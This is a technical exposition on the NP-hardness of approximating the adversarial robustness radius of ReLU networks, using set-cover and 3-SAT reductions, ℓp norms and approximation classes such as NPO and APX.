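At the input (0.34, 0.34, 0.34), each element gets 0.34 from each of the two sets that contain it. The three values vᵢ are therefore 0.68, their sum is 2.04, and F = 0.04, so this input is an adversarial example at distance 1.02. The radius is exactly 1. Each coordinate of the input counts towards two elements, so the sum of the vᵢ is at most twice the ℓ1 norm of the input, and F is positive only if the sum exceeds 2.

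The adversary can also exploit the network with the input (1, 0.01, 0). The first set then covers elements 1 and 2 completely, while element 3 gets only 0.01 from the second set. The sum is 2.01, so this input is an adversarial example even though element 3 is almost uncovered. Even if we raised the threshold so that every element needed full coverage, the input (½, ½, ½) would still provide it, at distance 1.5.

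On larger instances the radius can be much further from k. In one example, 1,023 elements and 1,023 sets are each numbered from 1 to 1,023 in binary, and a set contains an element if their two numbers share a 1 in an odd number of places. (Using two binary digits instead of ten gives the three-set example.) Each element lies in 512 sets, so setting every input to 1/512 covers everything at a distance of just under 2. But any nine whole sets leave some element uncovered, because nine homogeneous linear equations modulo 2 in ten unknown digits always have a nonzero solution. Here k = 10, while the network's radius is below 2.

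Allowing fractional inputs also makes the problem easy. If qᵢ is the shortfall of element i, the radius is the minimum sum of the inputs uⱼ subject to uⱼ ≥ 0, qᵢ ≥ 0, qᵢ ≥ 1 − sᵢ and a total shortfall of at most 1. This is a linear program, so a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact radius of every such network. Unless P = NP, it is therefore not NP-hard to compute or approximate the radius of these networks over real inputs.

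### The gate, the maxima and the minimum

Weng and colleagues repair the network by first passing each input through a gate made of two ReLU units:

tⱼ = max(0, uⱼ − (1 − 1/d)) − max(0, 1/d − uⱼ)

The gate's value rises from −1/d at uⱼ = 0 to 0 at uⱼ = 1/d, stays at 0 until uⱼ = 1 − 1/d, and then rises to 1/d at uⱼ = 1. It is therefore positive only when uⱼ > 1 − 1/d.

They also replace the sums, so that the value vᵢ of an element is the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain it, and the output F is the smallest vᵢ. At the all-zero input x, every gate has the value −1/d, so F = −1/d.

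In the three-set example, the gates are positive only for inputs above 2/3. The table gives the scores of both networks at several inputs.

| Input | ℓ1 distance from x | F, Boolean network | F, repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.333 |
| (1, 0.01, 0) | 1.01 | 0.01 | −0.323 |
| (0.34, 0.34, 0.34) | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (0.67, 0.67, 0) | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
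| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |

The inputs that added up fractions of sets are no longer adversarial examples. The point (0.67, 0.67, 0) is still an adversarial example, but two of its coordinates are above the threshold, and the two corresponding sets form a cover.

### Completeness and soundness

A gap reduction needs completeness, meaning that a small cover gives a nearby adversarial example, and soundness, meaning that if every cover is large, no adversarial example is nearby. Both follow because F(y) is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d form a cover. This is true because the minimum of the vᵢ is positive only if all of them are, and vᵢ is positive only if some set containing element i has an input above 1 − 1/d.

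To prove completeness, we take a smallest cover, set its k inputs to 1 and leave the others at 0. Every element then has the value 1/d, so F = 1/d and this point is an adversarial example at distance k. Lowering the k inputs to just above 1 − 1/d keeps F positive and brings the distance as close as we like to k(1 − 1/d).

For soundness, let y be any adversarial example. The sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d form a cover, so there are at least k of them. Each of these inputs adds more than 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 distance from x to y, so that distance is greater than k(1 − 1/d). Weng and colleagues state this claim for inputs between 0 and 1, but the argument holds for all real inputs.

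The radius is therefore exactly k(1 − 1/d). In the three-set example this is 2 · 2/3 = 4/3.

Suppose the smallest cover has either at most t sets or more than c·t sets, and it is NP-hard to tell which. The radius is then either at most t(1 − 1/d) or more than c·t(1 − 1/d). The ratio between these bounds is still c, so the reduction preserves the logarithmic gap of set cover. Weng and colleagues use the corner at distance k for completeness, which multiplies their ratio by 1 − 1/d. This loss vanishes as d grows, and placing the inputs just above the threshold avoids it.

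The result also applies to verifiers that return a certified radius but no adversarial example. If a verifier's certified radius is always at least 1/c of the true radius, multiplying it by c gives a number between the true radius and c times the true radius. Dividing that number by 1 − 1/d then gives an estimate of k with the same factor c. Weng and colleagues include this step because they want lower bounds on the radius, whereas approximation algorithms for set cover usually give upper bounds on k.

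The flat part of the gate makes this network unusually sensitive to how the classifier breaks ties. Weng and colleagues count y as an adversarial example only if F(y) > 0. If ties went to the rival label, inputs of 1/d would be enough to change the classification, and the radius would fall to k/d. In the three-set example, (1/3, 1/3, 0) would become an adversarial example at distance 2/3, half the previous radius. The radius would still be proportional to k, so it would still be hard to approximate.

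The proof doesn't need the flat part of the gate. The gate never falls as its input rises, so applying it once, after taking the maxima and the minimum of the raw inputs, gives the same output. The gate then only compares one number with 1 − 1/d, and a bias can replace it. If F is the minimum, over all elements, of the largest input among the sets containing that element, minus ½, then the radius is k/2. The maxima stop an adversary from adding up fractions, since two inputs of 0.34 have a sum of 0.68 but a maximum of 0.34.

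### Reading the construction as an L-reduction

Weng and colleagues prove only the gap, but their construction is also an L-reduction from set cover to the minimum-distortion problem, in which the solutions are adversarial examples and the goal is to minimize the distance from x. The derivation below is not in their paper.

The map f turns a set-cover instance into the repaired network together with the input x. The map g takes an adversarial example y and keeps the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d. By the soundness argument these sets always form a cover, so g returns a permitted solution however bad y is. Two conditions remain to be checked:

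1. The new optimum is k(1 − 1/d), which is at most k. So α = 1 works.
2. Let y have ℓ1 norm L, and let g(y) consist of m sets. Each of these sets has an input above 1 − 1/d, so m(1 − 1/d) < L, or m < L · d/(d − 1). Subtracting k from both sides gives m − k < d/(d − 1) · (L − k(1 − 1/d)). The bracket on the right is the distance of y's value from the new optimum, so β = d/(d − 1) works.

An L-reduction needs the same constants for every instance, but d/(d − 1) varies with the number of sets. This ratio is at most 2 when there are at least two sets, so we can use β = 2 throughout.

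For example, y = (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) in the three-set network has norm 2.1, about 0.77 above the optimum of 4/3. All three inputs exceed 2/3, so g keeps all three sets, one more than necessary. The second condition allows an excess of up to 1.5 · 0.77, or about 1.15, so it holds here.

The reduction preserves approximation factors better than these constants suggest. Dividing m < L · d/(d − 1) by k gives m/k < L/(k(1 − 1/d)), so if the adversarial example is within some factor of its optimum, the cover is within the same factor of its own. The reduction is therefore also strict, and it preserves both logarithmic factors and factors close to 1.

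No adversarial example lies at distance exactly k(1 − 1/d), so the optimum is an infimum and not a minimum. None of the inequalities depends on this. A version with a true minimum lets ties go to the rival label and uses the network without gates, with a bias of −1 instead of −½. Its radius is exactly k, attained at the corner that represents a smallest cover, and α = β = 1.

### What n counts

In the set-cover threshold, n can be the number of elements, but in the theorem about networks it is the number of neurons. The two are almost equal for the Boolean network, which has one hidden unit per element plus one output ReLU. The repaired network has more neurons because some single nodes have to be replaced by small networks. Weng and colleagues treat each maximum and the final minimum as the activation function of one of these nodes, but a ReLU unit can't compute a maximum of many numbers.

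The maximum of two numbers takes three ReLU units:

max(a, b) = max(0, b − a) + max(0, a) − max(0, −a)

The last two terms reproduce a. To find the maximum of more numbers, one can take the maximum of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat until one number remains. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) gives a count of 3 units for two numbers, 8 for three, and fewer than 6r − 3 for r numbers, in ⌈log₂ r⌉ hidden layers. A minimum takes the same number of units and layers, because it is minus the maximum of the negated numbers.

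The three-set network, for an instance with three elements, therefore needs 6 hidden units for its gates, 9 for the three maxima and 8 for the minimum, a total of 23 in four layers. In general, an element can lie in as many as d sets, so the network needs at most 6nd + 2d + 3n hidden units.

Measuring the gap in terms of neurons instead of elements could weaken the theorem. If an instance has n elements and about as many sets, the number of neurons N may be about a constant times n². Then ln N is about 2 ln n, so a gap of ln n is only about ½ ln N. The theorem therefore doesn't follow from the set-cover threshold alone, and we also need to know how many sets the hard instances have.

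The hard instances have far more elements than sets. Moshkovitz (2015) builds them in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover* from two-player games of the kind that Dinur and Steurer analysed. Each question to the first player gets its own copy of a large ground set U, and the instance has one set for each pair of a question to the second player and a possible answer to it. Uriel Feige's earlier reduction has the same outline.

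The logarithm comes from U, which has many different partitions into D parts. If the players' answers are consistent, the chosen sets contribute all D parts of the same partition, which cover a copy of U without overlap. If the answers are inconsistent, the parts come from different partitions and overlap as random sets would. Each part then misses any given element with probability 1 − 1/D, so after l parts a fraction of about e^(−l/D) remains uncovered. Covering all of U therefore takes about D ln |U| parts instead of D, a factor of ln |U| more.

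The instance has |U| elements for each question, so its total number of elements n is larger than |U|. For ln |U| to be close to ln n, U must be far larger than the game. Enlarging U adds elements but no sets, since the number of sets depends only on the questions and answers. In Dinur and Steurer's version, a game of size g gives at most g² sets and at least g^D elements, where D grows as the gap approaches ln n. The number of sets is then at most n^(2/D), or n^0.01 when D = 200.

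With so few sets, the number of neurons N is at most a constant times n^(1 + 2/D), so ln N is at most about (1 + 2/D) ln n. We can bring the factor 1 + 2/D as close to 1 as we like by choosing D large enough. The theorem is therefore correct when n counts actual ReLU units, but the proof needs the fact that the hard instances have so few sets, which Weng and colleagues don't mention.

We can also avoid the maxima and the minimum altogether with a different repair of the Boolean network, again not in their paper. Use one first-layer unit per set, hⱼ = max(0, uⱼ − ½), and one second-layer unit per element,

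qᵢ = max(0, 1 − K · Hᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the sum of hⱼ over the sets that contain element i, and K is a large constant. The output is F = 1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ). If some element has no set with an input above ½, its qᵢ is 1 and F can't be positive. So the sets with inputs above ½ again form a cover at every adversarial example, and the radius is at least k/2. Setting the inputs of a smallest cover to ½ + 1/K makes every qᵢ zero and F = 1, so the radius is at most k/2 + k/K. For K = 200 these bounds differ by 1%, and a larger K brings them closer.

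This network has n + d hidden units, which is 6 in the three-set example instead of 23. On the hard instances, n + d is only slightly larger than n, the number of elements.

It also has only two hidden layers, while the network of Weng and colleagues, which uses knockout trees, has up to 1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉. Nobody knows how many layers are needed to compute an exact maximum. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that, if width is unrestricted, two hidden layers are enough for up to twelve numbers and ⌈log₆(r/2)⌉ + 1 are enough for r numbers. For a thousand numbers that is 5 layers, compared with 10 for a knockout tree. This result doesn't affect the hardness of the radius, because the two-layer network shows that the hardness doesn't depend on exact maxima.

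The claim that no efficient algorithm approximates set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is too strong if read literally. Moshkovitz cites Petr Slavík's result that the greedy algorithm has a factor of ln n − ln ln n + O(1), where O(1) stands for a bounded term. This factor is itself of the form (1 − o(1)) ln n, because ln ln n becomes negligible next to ln n. The proofs instead rule out a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for each fixed ε > 0, which includes the 0.99 ln n in Weng and colleagues' abstract.

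They also attribute the set-cover threshold to three papers, but only Dinur and Steurer's proves it under the assumption P ≠ NP. According to Moshkovitz, the best factor previously known under that assumption was about 0.2 ln n.

The greedy algorithm also means that these networks cannot be used to prove hardness for a factor noticeably larger than ln n, where n is the number of elements. Anyone who knows the set-cover instance behind a network can run the greedy algorithm on it, then set the inputs for the chosen sets to just above the threshold. This gives an adversarial example at most about ln n times as far away as the nearest one.

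### Other norms

Weng and colleagues state their theorem only for the ℓ1 norm, but their network also gives a result for other norms. For a finite p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes in the inputs. An adversarial example still needs at least k inputs above 1 − 1/d, and raising the k inputs in a smallest cover just above that value is still enough. The ℓp radius is therefore (1 − 1/d) · k^(1/p).

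If two values of k differ by a factor of c, the corresponding radii differ only by a factor of c^(1/p), so the reduction rules out an approximation factor of about (ln n)^(1/p) rather than about ln n.

| Norm | Radius | Radius in the three-set example | Gap for n = 1,000,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1 − 1/d) · k | 1.333 | 13.8 |
| ℓ2 | (1 − 1/d) · k^(1/2) | 0.943 | 3.7 |
| ℓ3 | (1 − 1/d) · k^(1/3) | 0.840 | 2.4 |
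| ℓ10 | (1 − 1/d) · k^(1/10) | 0.715 | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 − 1/d | 0.667 | 1 |

The last column gives the p-th root of ln n, leaving out lower-order terms. For every finite p, the gap still grows without limit as n grows, though very slowly when p is large. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for the ℓp radius for any finite p, including p = 2.

The reduction gives no hardness result for ℓ∞. Only the largest change to a single input counts, so an adversary who raises one input to just above 1 − 1/d can raise all the others to the same level without increasing the distortion. The collection of all the sets is always a cover, so the radius is 1 − 1/d regardless of the size of the smallest cover. This is a serious limitation, because ℓ∞ is a standard choice in practice. Reluplex, the exact solver that Weng and colleagues compare their bounds with, finds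 the minimum distortion for ℓ∞ and needs an extension to handle even ℓ1.

Changing the gate or its threshold wouldn't give a hardness proof for ℓ∞. In all of these networks, F never falls when an input rises, so its largest value on an ℓ∞ ball is at the corner where every input is highest. Running the network once at that corner shows whether the ball is safe, and bisection then finds the radius quickly. A hardness proof needs a network in which raising an input can also lower F. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas have this property, because raising a variable's input makes the variable true and its negation false.

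## When no finite factor can be guaranteed

Networks built from set-cover instances can be used to prove hardness only up to a factor of about ln n, because the greedy algorithm approximates set cover within that factor. This limit doesn't apply to networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because they may have no adversarial example at all.

### A radius that is finite or infinite

One classifier compares the number of satisfied clauses with m − ½. At the centre of the cube, its ℓ∞ radius is below ½ if the formula is satisfiable and infinite otherwise.

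Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned an estimate V between the radius and c times the radius. Then V would be finite if the formula is satisfiable and infinite otherwise, so checking whether V is finite would decide 3-SAT. This argument works for any finite c, even one that depends on the network's size. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for the robustness radius of ReLU networks. This holds in every norm, since a radius that is finite in one norm is finite in all of them. It also applies to verifiers that return a certified radius, because a fixed fraction of an infinite radius is still infinite.

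*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* uses the same kind of contrast for a network's largest output and its Lipschitz constant, but with zero in place of infinity.

The argument is correct but somewhat artificial, because the algorithm fails only because it can't determine whether the rival label ever occurs. Anyone who uses an image classifier knows that it gives different labels to different images. If it labels one photograph a cat and another a dog, the distance between them is an upper bound on the radius at the cat photograph. We should therefore consider the case where the radius is certain to be finite.

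### A second adversarial region

The problem stays just as hard, up to exponential factors. To show this, we can reuse the maxima and the minimum from the set-cover network, this time with negations. Each variable gets one input, and x is the all-zeros input. The literal a has the value u_a, and "not a" has the value −u_a. Let A(u) be the minimum, over all clauses, of the largest of the clause's three literal values. For a small ε > 0, the network computes

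F(u) = max(A(u) − ε, u₁ − 1)

At x every literal is 0, so F = −ε and x is safely on its own side of the border.

F can become positive in two ways. The first term is positive when every clause contains a literal with a value above ε. A literal and its negation have opposite signs, so they can't both be above ε. Setting every literal above ε to true therefore gives a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. The second term is positive when u₁ > 1, which puts an adversarial region at distance exactly 1 from x in every norm.

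- If the formula is satisfiable, take a satisfying assignment and set each input just above ε for true or just below −ε for false. The radius is therefore at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm and at most ε · n^(1/p) in the ℓp norm, where n is the number of variables.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the region u₁ > 1 is left, and the radius is exactly 1.

For example, three variables allow eight clauses of three literals, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the eight are unsatisfiable. If the clause (a or b or c) is removed, the only assignment that satisfies the other seven makes all three variables false. With ε = 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, the radii are as follows.

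| Norm | Radius, seven clauses | Radius, eight clauses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.00000095 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| ℓ2 | 0.00000165 | 1 | about 605,000 |
| ℓ1 | 0.00000286 | 1 | about 350,000 |

The seven-clause network has F = ε at the point (−2ε, −2ε, −2ε), so this point is an adversarial example. The eighth clause has the value −2ε there, and adding it lowers F to −3ε.

We can choose ε = 2⁻ᵏ, where k is any polynomial in n. Writing down this one bias takes about k bits, so the instance still has polynomial length. The ratio between the two radii is then at least 2ᵏ/n. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an exponential factor such as 2ⁿ, or even 2 to the power n¹⁰, in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ∞.

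Hardness results for finite radii can't be much stronger than this. Sälzer and Lange's bound on the length of solutions implies that a finite, nonzero ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius lies between 2^(−q) and 2^q, where q is polynomial in the length of the instance. An algorithm that always answers 2^q therefore approximates such a radius within a factor of 2^(2q) without analysing the network.

The construction works with other 3-SAT networks too, but two steps need care. First, the network has to clip its inputs to the cube. Sälzer and Lange's function with one hidden layer adds up terms |z − ½|, which keep growing outside the cube. Once we have shrunk the cube to size ε, a ball of radius 1 reaches far beyond it, and without clipping, those terms can create adversarial examples that correspond to no assignment. Second, if x is the corner (0, …, 0), the reduction has to test the all-false assignment before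 it builds the network, because x represents that assignment and already has the rival label if the assignment satisfies the formula. Placing x at the centre makes this test unnecessary.

### The nearest published result

This argument follows from exact hardness in a few lines, but nobody seems to have published it for the robustness radius. The closest result comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to someone's data that would have changed a model's decision, so finding the best one is much like finding the nearest adversarial example.

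Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) proved in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate such explanations within a factor of 2^p(n) for any polynomial p, where n is the number of nodes in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs are binary, and the quantity to minimise is the squared error between the network's output and the desired output plus the cost of changing the input.

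The proof also starts from 3-SAT. The desired output is 0, and the network outputs 0 on inputs that represent satisfying assignments and at least a large number M on all others. Suppose a change costs at most 100 and we want to rule out a factor of 2²⁰. The proof then sets M = √(100 · 2²⁰) + 1 = 10,241. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimum is at most 100, so an algorithm that guarantees this factor must return a solution with a value of at most 100 · 2²⁰ = 104,857,600. This is less than M², so the network outputs 0 on this solution, which therefore represents a satisfying assignment.

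The exponential gap is in the squared error, so it doesn't carry over to distances. With binary inputs, the distance is the number of changed inputs, which always lies between 1 and the total number of inputs, so two distances can't differ by an exponential factor. The second-region argument covers continuous inputs, but Artelt and colleagues state that their theorems don't.

### Slopes, margins and precision

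In the example, F has to rise by only 2⁻²⁰ to change the label. If we multiply F by 2²⁰, the classifier stays the same, but F now rises from −1 to 0 within a millionth of a unit. The same classifier can therefore have a tiny margin at x or a very steep F, depending on how we scale the output. Limiting the Lipschitz constant alone doesn't help, because we can always meet the limit by scaling the output down.

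Limiting the size of the weights doesn't help either, because apart from the bias ε, the network needs only weights of 1 and −1 and a few simple biases. Even if every weight and bias must be a short number, which excludes 2⁻ᵏ, a chain of k units that each halve their input can compute 2⁻ᵏ from 1.

Depth can produce steep functions in the same way. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* encodes an assignment in the digits of a single input and tests the clauses one after another, with at most four units per layer. The layers that evaluate the clauses have a combined Lipschitz constant of 4^Θ(mn), so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of clauses times the number of variables. Each weight in the network needs at most polynomially many bits.

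Small random noise can erase an exponential gap, however. If we add noise of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias, it overwhelms a bias of 2⁻²⁰, and the ratio of a million disappears. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the contrast between a finite and an infinite radius can survive such noise.

Soltanalian starts from Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 9/10 of the clauses can be true. Each formula is turned into a network with one hidden layer and four hidden units per clause. The network's maximum output on the cube is exactly one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together. For 600 clauses, this output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if no more than 9/10 of the clauses can be true, and the threshold is 190. Adding Gaussian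 noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias moves the maximum across the threshold with probability at most e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses. For 600 clauses, this bound is e⁻⁷⁵. Larger formulas have more parameters affected by noise, but the margin between the maximum and the threshold grows at the same rate.

Therefore, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all networks with this kind of noise, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. In this example, the network outputs −100 at the centre of the cube, far below the threshold, so the centre almost certainly keeps its label. An algorithm that approximates the radius at the centre within any finite factor, counting only adversarial examples inside the cube, would decide the same question, so it is ruled out too.

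### Limits that bound the factor

The factor stays bounded only if we fix the input range, the margin and the Lipschitz constant together. Suppose every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, x is the centre of this box, and we measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Let γ = −F(x) be the margin and L the Lipschitz constant of F. F must rise by γ to change the label, and a change of size r raises it by at most L · r, so the radius is at least γ/L. If the box contains an adversarial example, the radius is at most 1, so an algorithm that always answers 1 is within a factor of L/γ.

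Beating the trivial factor is NP-hard. The two-region network has L = 1 and γ = ε, because taking maxima and minima never increases the slope. The trivial factor is then 1/ε, and the reduction rules out every smaller factor. It works for any ε below 1, so the network doesn't need extreme numbers. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 1 and −1, the radius is either at most 0.1 or exactly 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below 10 unless P = NP. Because ε can be made as small as needed, this reduction rules out every constant factor for ℓ∞, where the set-cover reduction showed no hardness.

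Fixed precision for the inputs has a similar effect. Consider images whose pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, and let x be the grey image with every pixel at 128. Any other image differs from x by at least 1 and at most 128 in the ℓ∞ norm, so always answering 128 gives a factor of 128. Now let u be the change from x, and let

F(u) = max(A(u) − ½, −u₁ − 127.5)

If the formula is satisfiable, changing each pixel by one level is enough to change the label. Otherwise, the label changes only if the first pixel drops to 0, a change of 128 levels. Approximating the robustness radius within any factor below 128 is therefore NP-hard.

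We could also ask for an estimate with bounded additive error, which differs from the radius by at most a fixed amount. This is a reasonable goal because the difference between radii of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ is unlikely to matter in practice. If inputs lie between −1 and 1, any finite ℓ∞ radius at the centre is between 0 and 1, so an estimate of ½ is always within ½ of it. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.45 is NP-hard, because with ε = 0.05 the estimate would be at most 0.5 for satisfiable formulas and at least 0.55 for the others.

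Allowing some tolerance in the output doesn't remove the hardness either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* considers a version of verification where the answer must be yes if some output comes within δ of a target region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, with either answer allowed in between. This problem is NP-complete even with six units per layer, both for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as tanh. But δ is part of the problem instance, so it may shrink as the networks grow.

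### The logarithmic factor under these limits

The set-cover result of Weng and colleagues satisfies all these limits. In the version without gates, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the margin at x is ½, and the Lipschitz constant is 1 in every ℓp norm. Steep functions or long numbers therefore can't explain the result's logarithmic gap in the ℓ1 norm.

A larger gap is possible under the same limits, because the ℓ1 norm adds up changes over many inputs. We can move the second adversarial region further away by giving the network N extra inputs w₁, …, w_N and letting

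F(u, w) = max(A(u) − ½, min(w₁, …, w_N) − ½)

If the formula is satisfiable, the ℓ1 radius is at most n/2. If it is not, an adversary has to raise all the extra inputs above ½, and the radius is exactly N/2. With n = 100 variables and N = 1,000,000 extra inputs, the radius is either at most 50 or exactly 500,000, a ratio of at least 10,000. Such a network has about six million neurons, and the natural logarithm of six million is less than 16.

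In the ℓ1 norm, we can rule out an approximation factor of s^(1 − δ) for every δ > 0, where s is the number of neurons, by making N a large power of the formula's size. So the threshold for general ReLU networks in this norm is not logarithmic, even when their weights are moderate. For other finite p, the gap is the p-th root of N/n.

The set-cover result still applies to monotone networks, in which raising an input never lowers F. Both arguments in this section require negations, so they don't cover monotone networks. For monotone networks on a box, the corner test that determines the ℓ∞ radius also determines whether the radius is finite. However, the set-cover networks are monotone, and approximating their ℓ1 radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n is still NP-hard.

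## Why L-reductions fail for the largest safe radius and gap reductions do not

The L-reduction from set cover uses a map g that turns each adversarial example into a cover. Verifiers, however, return safe radii. The largest safe radius problem has the same optimal value, but the L-reduction fails for it because g has no adversarial example to turn into a cover.

### Two problems with the same optimum

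The minimum-distortion problem is to find an adversarial example as close to x as possible, and the maximum-radius problem is to find a safe radius as large as possible. The robustness radius is the optimum of both, so a method can define it through one problem and compute it through the other. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, defines robustness as the smallest distance from x to the decision boundary, then computes it by fitting the largest ball around x into a union of polytopes.

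The solutions approach the optimum from opposite sides. As *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) explains, an attack that flips the label gives an upper bound on the radius, while methods that solve a relaxed version of the problem give a lower bound. The repaired three-set network, whose ℓ1 radius is 4/3, shows the difference:

| | Minimum-distortion problem | Maximum-radius problem |
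|---|---|---|
| Solution | an adversarial example | a safe radius |
| Goal | minimise its distance from x | maximise it |
| Example | (1, 1, 0), at distance 2 | 1 |
| Bound on the robustness radius | upper | lower |
| How to check a solution | run the network once | answer the safety question |

Problems in NPO must have short solutions that can be checked and scored in polynomial time. The minimum-distortion problem qualifies if we limit each coordinate to polynomially many digits, which hardly changes the optimum. The maximum-radius problem has even shorter solutions, and each radius is its own score. But checking that a radius is safe is coNP-complete, so the maximum-radius problem is not in NPO unless P = NP.

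A minimisation problem and a maximisation problem with the same optimum can both be in NPO. For example, the largest flow through a system of pipes equals the smallest total capacity of a cut, which is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the drain. Flows and cuts are both easy to check, so one can quickly prove lower and upper bounds on the optimum.

The robustness radius probably has no such pair. If the radius were the optimum of a maximisation problem in NPO, that problem's solutions would be short proofs of safety, and NP would equal coNP. *Structure in Approximation Classes*, by Crescenzi, Kann and colleagues, cites the more general result that, unless NP = coNP, some maximisation problems in NPO can't be rewritten as minimisation problems in NPO.

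### The L-reduction, clause by clause

An L-reduction requires a map f for instances, a map g for solutions, a bound on the new optimum (with the constant α) and a bound on the error (with the constant β). Ausiello and Paschos also require both problems to be in NPO, which already excludes the maximum-radius problem. We can drop that requirement and see which of the other four still hold.

The map f still works for the largest safe radius, because it turns a set-cover instance into a network and an input in the same way whichever problem we then pose about them. The optimum is still k(1 − 1/d), where k is the size of the smallest cover and d is the number of sets, so the bound on the optimum still holds with α = 1.

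The L-reduction fails at the map g, which has to turn a solution into a cover. When the solution was an adversarial example, g kept the sets whose inputs exceeded 1 − 1/d. A safe radius is a single number, with no inputs from which to choose sets. A safe radius of 1.3, for example, implies that every cover needs at least two sets, but it doesn't identify sets that form a cover. Without a suitable g, the bound on the error can't hold either, because it compares the size of the cover that g returns with k.

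A number could still, in principle, encode a cover. Suppose set j has the threshold wⱼ = 1 + 2⁻ʲ, and let F be the minimum, over all elements, of the largest uⱼ − wⱼ among the sets containing that element. The ℓ1 radius at the all-zeros input is then the smallest sum of thresholds of any cover. In the three-set example, the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, and the covers with two sets have sums of 2.75, 2.625 and 2.375. The radius is 2.375, or 10.011 in binary. The digits after the point are 0, 1 and 1, which correspond to leaving out the first set and taking the other two, and those two sets form a smallest cover.

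This works only if we know the radius exactly. The radius 2.3 is safe and only about 3% too small, but in binary it begins 10.010. Decoding those digits gives only the second set, which doesn't contain element 1.

Could a cleverer encoding tolerate such errors? Not unless P = NP. Suppose there were an L-reduction from set cover to the maximum-radius problem, using any kind of network and any constants α and β. We could then solve set cover exactly:

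1. The smallest cover has at most d sets, so the network's radius is at most αd. List the radii 0, 1/(2β), 2/(2β) and so on up to αd.
2. Apply g to every radius on the list, stopping any run that exceeds g's time limit.
3. Discard every output that isn't a cover and return the smallest cover that remains.

At least one radius on the list is safe and at most 1/(2β) below the optimum. By the error bound, g returns a cover for this radius whose size is within ½ of k. Sizes are whole numbers, so this cover has exactly k sets. We don't need to know which radius produced it or which radii are safe, because covers are easy to check. With α = 1, β = 2 and 100 sets, the procedure applies g only 401 times.

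The same argument rules out L-reductions from Max-3SAT, or from any other NPO problem whose values are whole numbers of at most polynomial size. It works because a solution to the largest-safe-radius problem is a single number, so one can try all the relevant values. It doesn't apply to the minimum-distortion problem, where a solution is an adversarial example with many coordinates and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

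Crescenzi and colleagues give strong evidence that L-reductions from maximisation problems don't always preserve approximation factors, even within NPO. Set cover is a minimisation problem, and the L-reduction from it to the minimum-distortion problem does preserve them.

### What "APX-hard" can mean here

A problem is APX-hard if every problem in APX reduces to it by an approximation-preserving reduction, and APX-complete if it is also in APX. APX contains only problems in NPO, and the maximum-radius problem is not in NPO unless P = NP, so it can't be APX-complete unless P = NP. Whether it can be APX-hard depends on how we read the definition. *Completeness in approximation classes*, part of a catalogue of NPO problems, defines these reductions only between NPO problems, so on that reading APX-hardness is not defined for problems outside NPO.

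Even if we extended the definition to problems outside NPO, the maximum-radius problem wouldn't be APX-hard unless P = NP. Crescenzi and colleagues use AP-reductions, which are more flexible than L-reductions because both maps may depend on the factor we want. If a solution of the new problem is within a factor r of the optimum, g must return a solution of the old problem within a factor 1 + c(r − 1) of that problem's optimum, for some constant c.

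We can again try a list of candidate radii. A finite, nonzero ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius lies between 2^(−q) and 2^q, where q is polynomial in the length of the instance. For r = 1.01, we start at 2^(−q) and repeatedly multiply by 1.01, which gives about 139q candidates, and then add 0 and infinity. At least one candidate is safe and within a factor of 1.01 of the largest safe radius, so the best solution that g returns is within a factor of 1 + 0.01c of the optimum for the original problem. The same method works for every r above 1. So if every problem in APX had an AP-reduction to the maximum-radius problem, they would all have a PTAS, and P would equal NP.

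L-reductions fail to show that the largest safe radius is APX-hard, even though no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within any finite factor unless P = NP. An L-reduction must let us use solutions to one problem to solve another, and a safe radius doesn't contain enough information for that.

The minimum-distortion problem is APX-hard, and in the ℓ1 norm it is NPO-complete. To show this, we can start from minimum weighted satisfiability, which Crescenzi and colleagues prove NPO-complete. In that problem, each variable of a formula has a weight, and the task is to satisfy the formula while minimizing the total weight of the true variables.

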